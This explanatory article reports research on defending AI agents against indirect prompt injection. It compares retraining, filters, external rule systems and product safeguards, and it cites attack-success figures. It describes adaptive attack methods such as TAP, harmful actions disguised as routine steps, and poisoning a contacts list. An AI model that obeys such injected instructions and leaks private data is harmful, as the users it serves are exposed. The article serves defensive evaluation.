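The defender's training is meant to avoid a common side effect, in which the agent learns to give up whenever it reads something suspicious. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole run, so an agent that ignores the attack but leaves the summary unfinished gets zero, the same as one that sends out the contract. PIPETTE teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

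It also gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the developers know exactly what hostile text they planted, so they can calculate how likely each token would be if someone had warned the model about it:

token reward = log [P(token | told to ignore the attack) / P(token | told to follow the attack)].

A positive value means the token fits the safe behaviour better. The finished agent gets no such warning and must recognise the attack itself.

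With both changes in place, the two methods that revise their attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 cases on the three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, the stronger method's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10.0%. Both methods used a small attacking model, though, and its instructions did not mention PIPETTE's two checks. An attacker who set out to fool those checks might do better. He and colleagues also collected their training attacks only from the original model, so they may have missed weaknesses that the retraining created. They leave further rounds to future work.

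### The cost in usefulness

He and colleagues also compared PIPETTE with filters and external restrictions on Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of figures are averages over five static attacks, each tried on 420 AgentDojo cases:

| Repair | Attack succeeded | User's task done under attack | User's task done without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
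| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON (second run to detect attacks) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL (external restriction) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (retraining) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The middle column includes finished tasks where the attack also succeeded. The last column comes from one run of 97 tasks, so PIPETTE's gain over the original model is only three tasks and may be noise.

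PromptGuard and PIGuard did not interfere with the agent's work here until an attack arrived, when they discarded the entire tool result, including information the agent needed. If the email assistant's mailbox search returned twenty messages as one result, a single hostile email could keep the other nineteen out of the summary.

CaMeL has one model write a plan from the user's request alone, while another model with no tools reads the untrusted text. No email, hostile or harmless, can then add a step to the plan. This suits "Summarise my unread mail" much better than "Answer whatever needs answering", because the plan for the second request depends on what the messages contain.

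Retraining can make a model less useful even when nobody is attacking it. With the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections, standard methods cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. PIPETTE avoided this loss, but on the larger Qwen3.6-27B it lowered task completion under adaptive attack from 97.5% to 90.0% or 87.5%, depending on the method. PIPETTE's developers made this comparison themselves, and a filter might reduce usefulness less around a stronger model.

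### Why the retest needs new attacks

After a repair, the team should replay the attack that worked before, but a good result can be very misleading. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a result nearly misled researchers at Google DeepMind. They had built attacks that made Gemini 2.0 send out private information, and had used adversarial training to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing the old attacks, the ASR per prompt fell from 92% to 18%.

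They then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, aimed at extracting a passport number from the user's conversation. The hostile text was in either an email or a calendar event. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each method's best attack succeeded, for Gemini 2.0 and then 2.5:

| Attack method | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which branches into many rewordings and drops the weak ones | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
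| Actor Critic, which also searches in ordinary language | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still worked almost every time in the calendar scenario. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new attacks.

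Filters and changes to the prompt had similar problems. Shi and colleagues tested eight such defences on Gemini 2.0 against the same three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks built with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks built without it. In the other eight, the older attacks did better, perhaps because the defence made feedback less useful in the search for new attacks without removing the weakness. A retest therefore needs both old and new attacks.

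A defence can also fail against a new static attack. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) cites an earlier report that spotlighting cut attack success on GPT models from above 50% to below 2% on a fixed set of attacks. In PIPETTE's tests on Qwen3-4B, an attack that imitated the chat format succeeded in 45.7% of cases with spotlighting and 46.2% without. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

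Combining repairs can help. Shi and colleagues added a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. Against TAP in the calendar scenario, the attack success rate was 94.6% with retraining alone, 10.8% with the warning alone on Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% with both. Most of the protection in this scenario evidently came from the warning. However, the warning could also block legitimate requests, such as sending a user's passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works against their simple one-step attacks but may fail against longer ones.

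Retraining reduced Gemini's general ability less than it did that of the small open models. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard.

### Rules enforced outside the model

A program that blocks attachments to unknown addresses can't be persuaded to make an exception, which is a good reason to prefer it to a filter that relies on judgement. But in the summary of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned that every such system they reviewed had been "validated only on static benchmarks", the method that had made earlier defences look strong.

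That claim is too sweeping. The paper itself acknowledges that the developers of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, had already tried adaptive attacks, with success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Another group had retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. The narrower warning that nobody had put these systems through a common, independent test with strong adaptive attacks is well supported. LaunchSafe, the company that gave the warning, also builds its own security tools on the same principle, so it had little to gain by exaggerating this weakness.

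Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo workplaces. Progent cut the average ASR per case from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack that disguised the harmful action as a routine step, hoping the language model that updates Progent's rules would permit it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is weak evidence of a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. In Workspace, the setting most like the email assistant, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the test cannot show whether Progent protects the agent there. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 56.3% to 28.5% in Workspace. Across all three workplaces, it fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent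 used about 15 times as many model calls per task.

A weak model wrote the rules in that test, and rules from a better model might have let more useful work through. In tests reported by CaMeL's developers, a much stronger model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL.

Even perfect control over actions would not prevent every attack. A ban on sending contracts to strangers would not stop a hostile email from making the assistant leave a deadline out of its summary. Rules are also hard to write for tasks in which untrusted text has to influence an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when someone emails an invitation. The application can ask the user to approve such actions, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* combines human approval with fixed rules and tracking of untrusted data. But users who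 see many approval requests may stop reading them.

A red team testing a rule should look for harm that the rule permits. For example, if the assistant may send attachments to anyone in the user's contacts, the attacker could first try to get an address added to the contacts. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind, but name them as the next experiment.

### Results for a model and results for a product

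A result for a protected product is weak evidence about the same model without the protection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that Claude Opus 5's clean result in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios holds only with auto mode, a set of safeguards in the company's products. One safeguard checks what the model is about to read for hostile instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the software carries them out.

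Without these safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used its thinking step, and in 15 when it did not. The older Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking, failed in 81 scenarios on its own but in only one with auto mode. Since a far weaker model did almost as well behind the same safeguards, they are probably the main reason for the zero result.

A company that builds its email assistant on Opus 5 with its own software should therefore use the 11 failures as its starting estimate, unless it adds comparable protection. Even for Anthropic's products, no failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. Anthropic says the attackers refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but they may not have practised against auto mode. The comparison also includes no figure for how much harmless work auto mode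 blocks.

Adding only the safeguard that checks incoming text had less consistent results. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, Opus 5 failed in 13 scenarios without the safeguard and 4 with it. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 8 without it and 11 with it, even though the attack success rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%.

These results are from July, but readers of newer system cards also have to check which safeguards were on before comparing models.

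### Retesting in other languages and media

Developers have published little evidence that their repairs work as well in other languages as in English. Shi and colleagues translated successful English attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of them less successful, but some weak attacks improved, most of all in Chinese. They tested Gemini 2.0 without defences, so the results do not show whether the retraining of Gemini 2.5 also helped in other languages. They also expect spotlighting to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, because their version inserts markers that break up words, and in those languages a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

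Coverage of images is somewhat better. Anthropic's browser tests include attacks that the model sees in screenshots. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Attacks succeeded in one of them, with or without the safeguard on incoming text. Wallace and colleagues do not report separate GPT-5.6 results for images and text, or for different languages. Shi and colleagues leave images, audio and video to future work.

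The email assistant's team can fill part of this gap with the attack it has already reproduced. After the repair, the team could run the original email, a Yoruba translation and a scanned invoice containing the same instruction, and then let an attacker revise each version. It should also run the Yoruba and scanned versions before the repair, because if the attack never worked in Yoruba, its failure after the repair isn't evidence that the repair worked. The team also needs a harmless counterpart to each version, because a new filter might stop the Yoruba attack by blocking all the Lagos office's mail.
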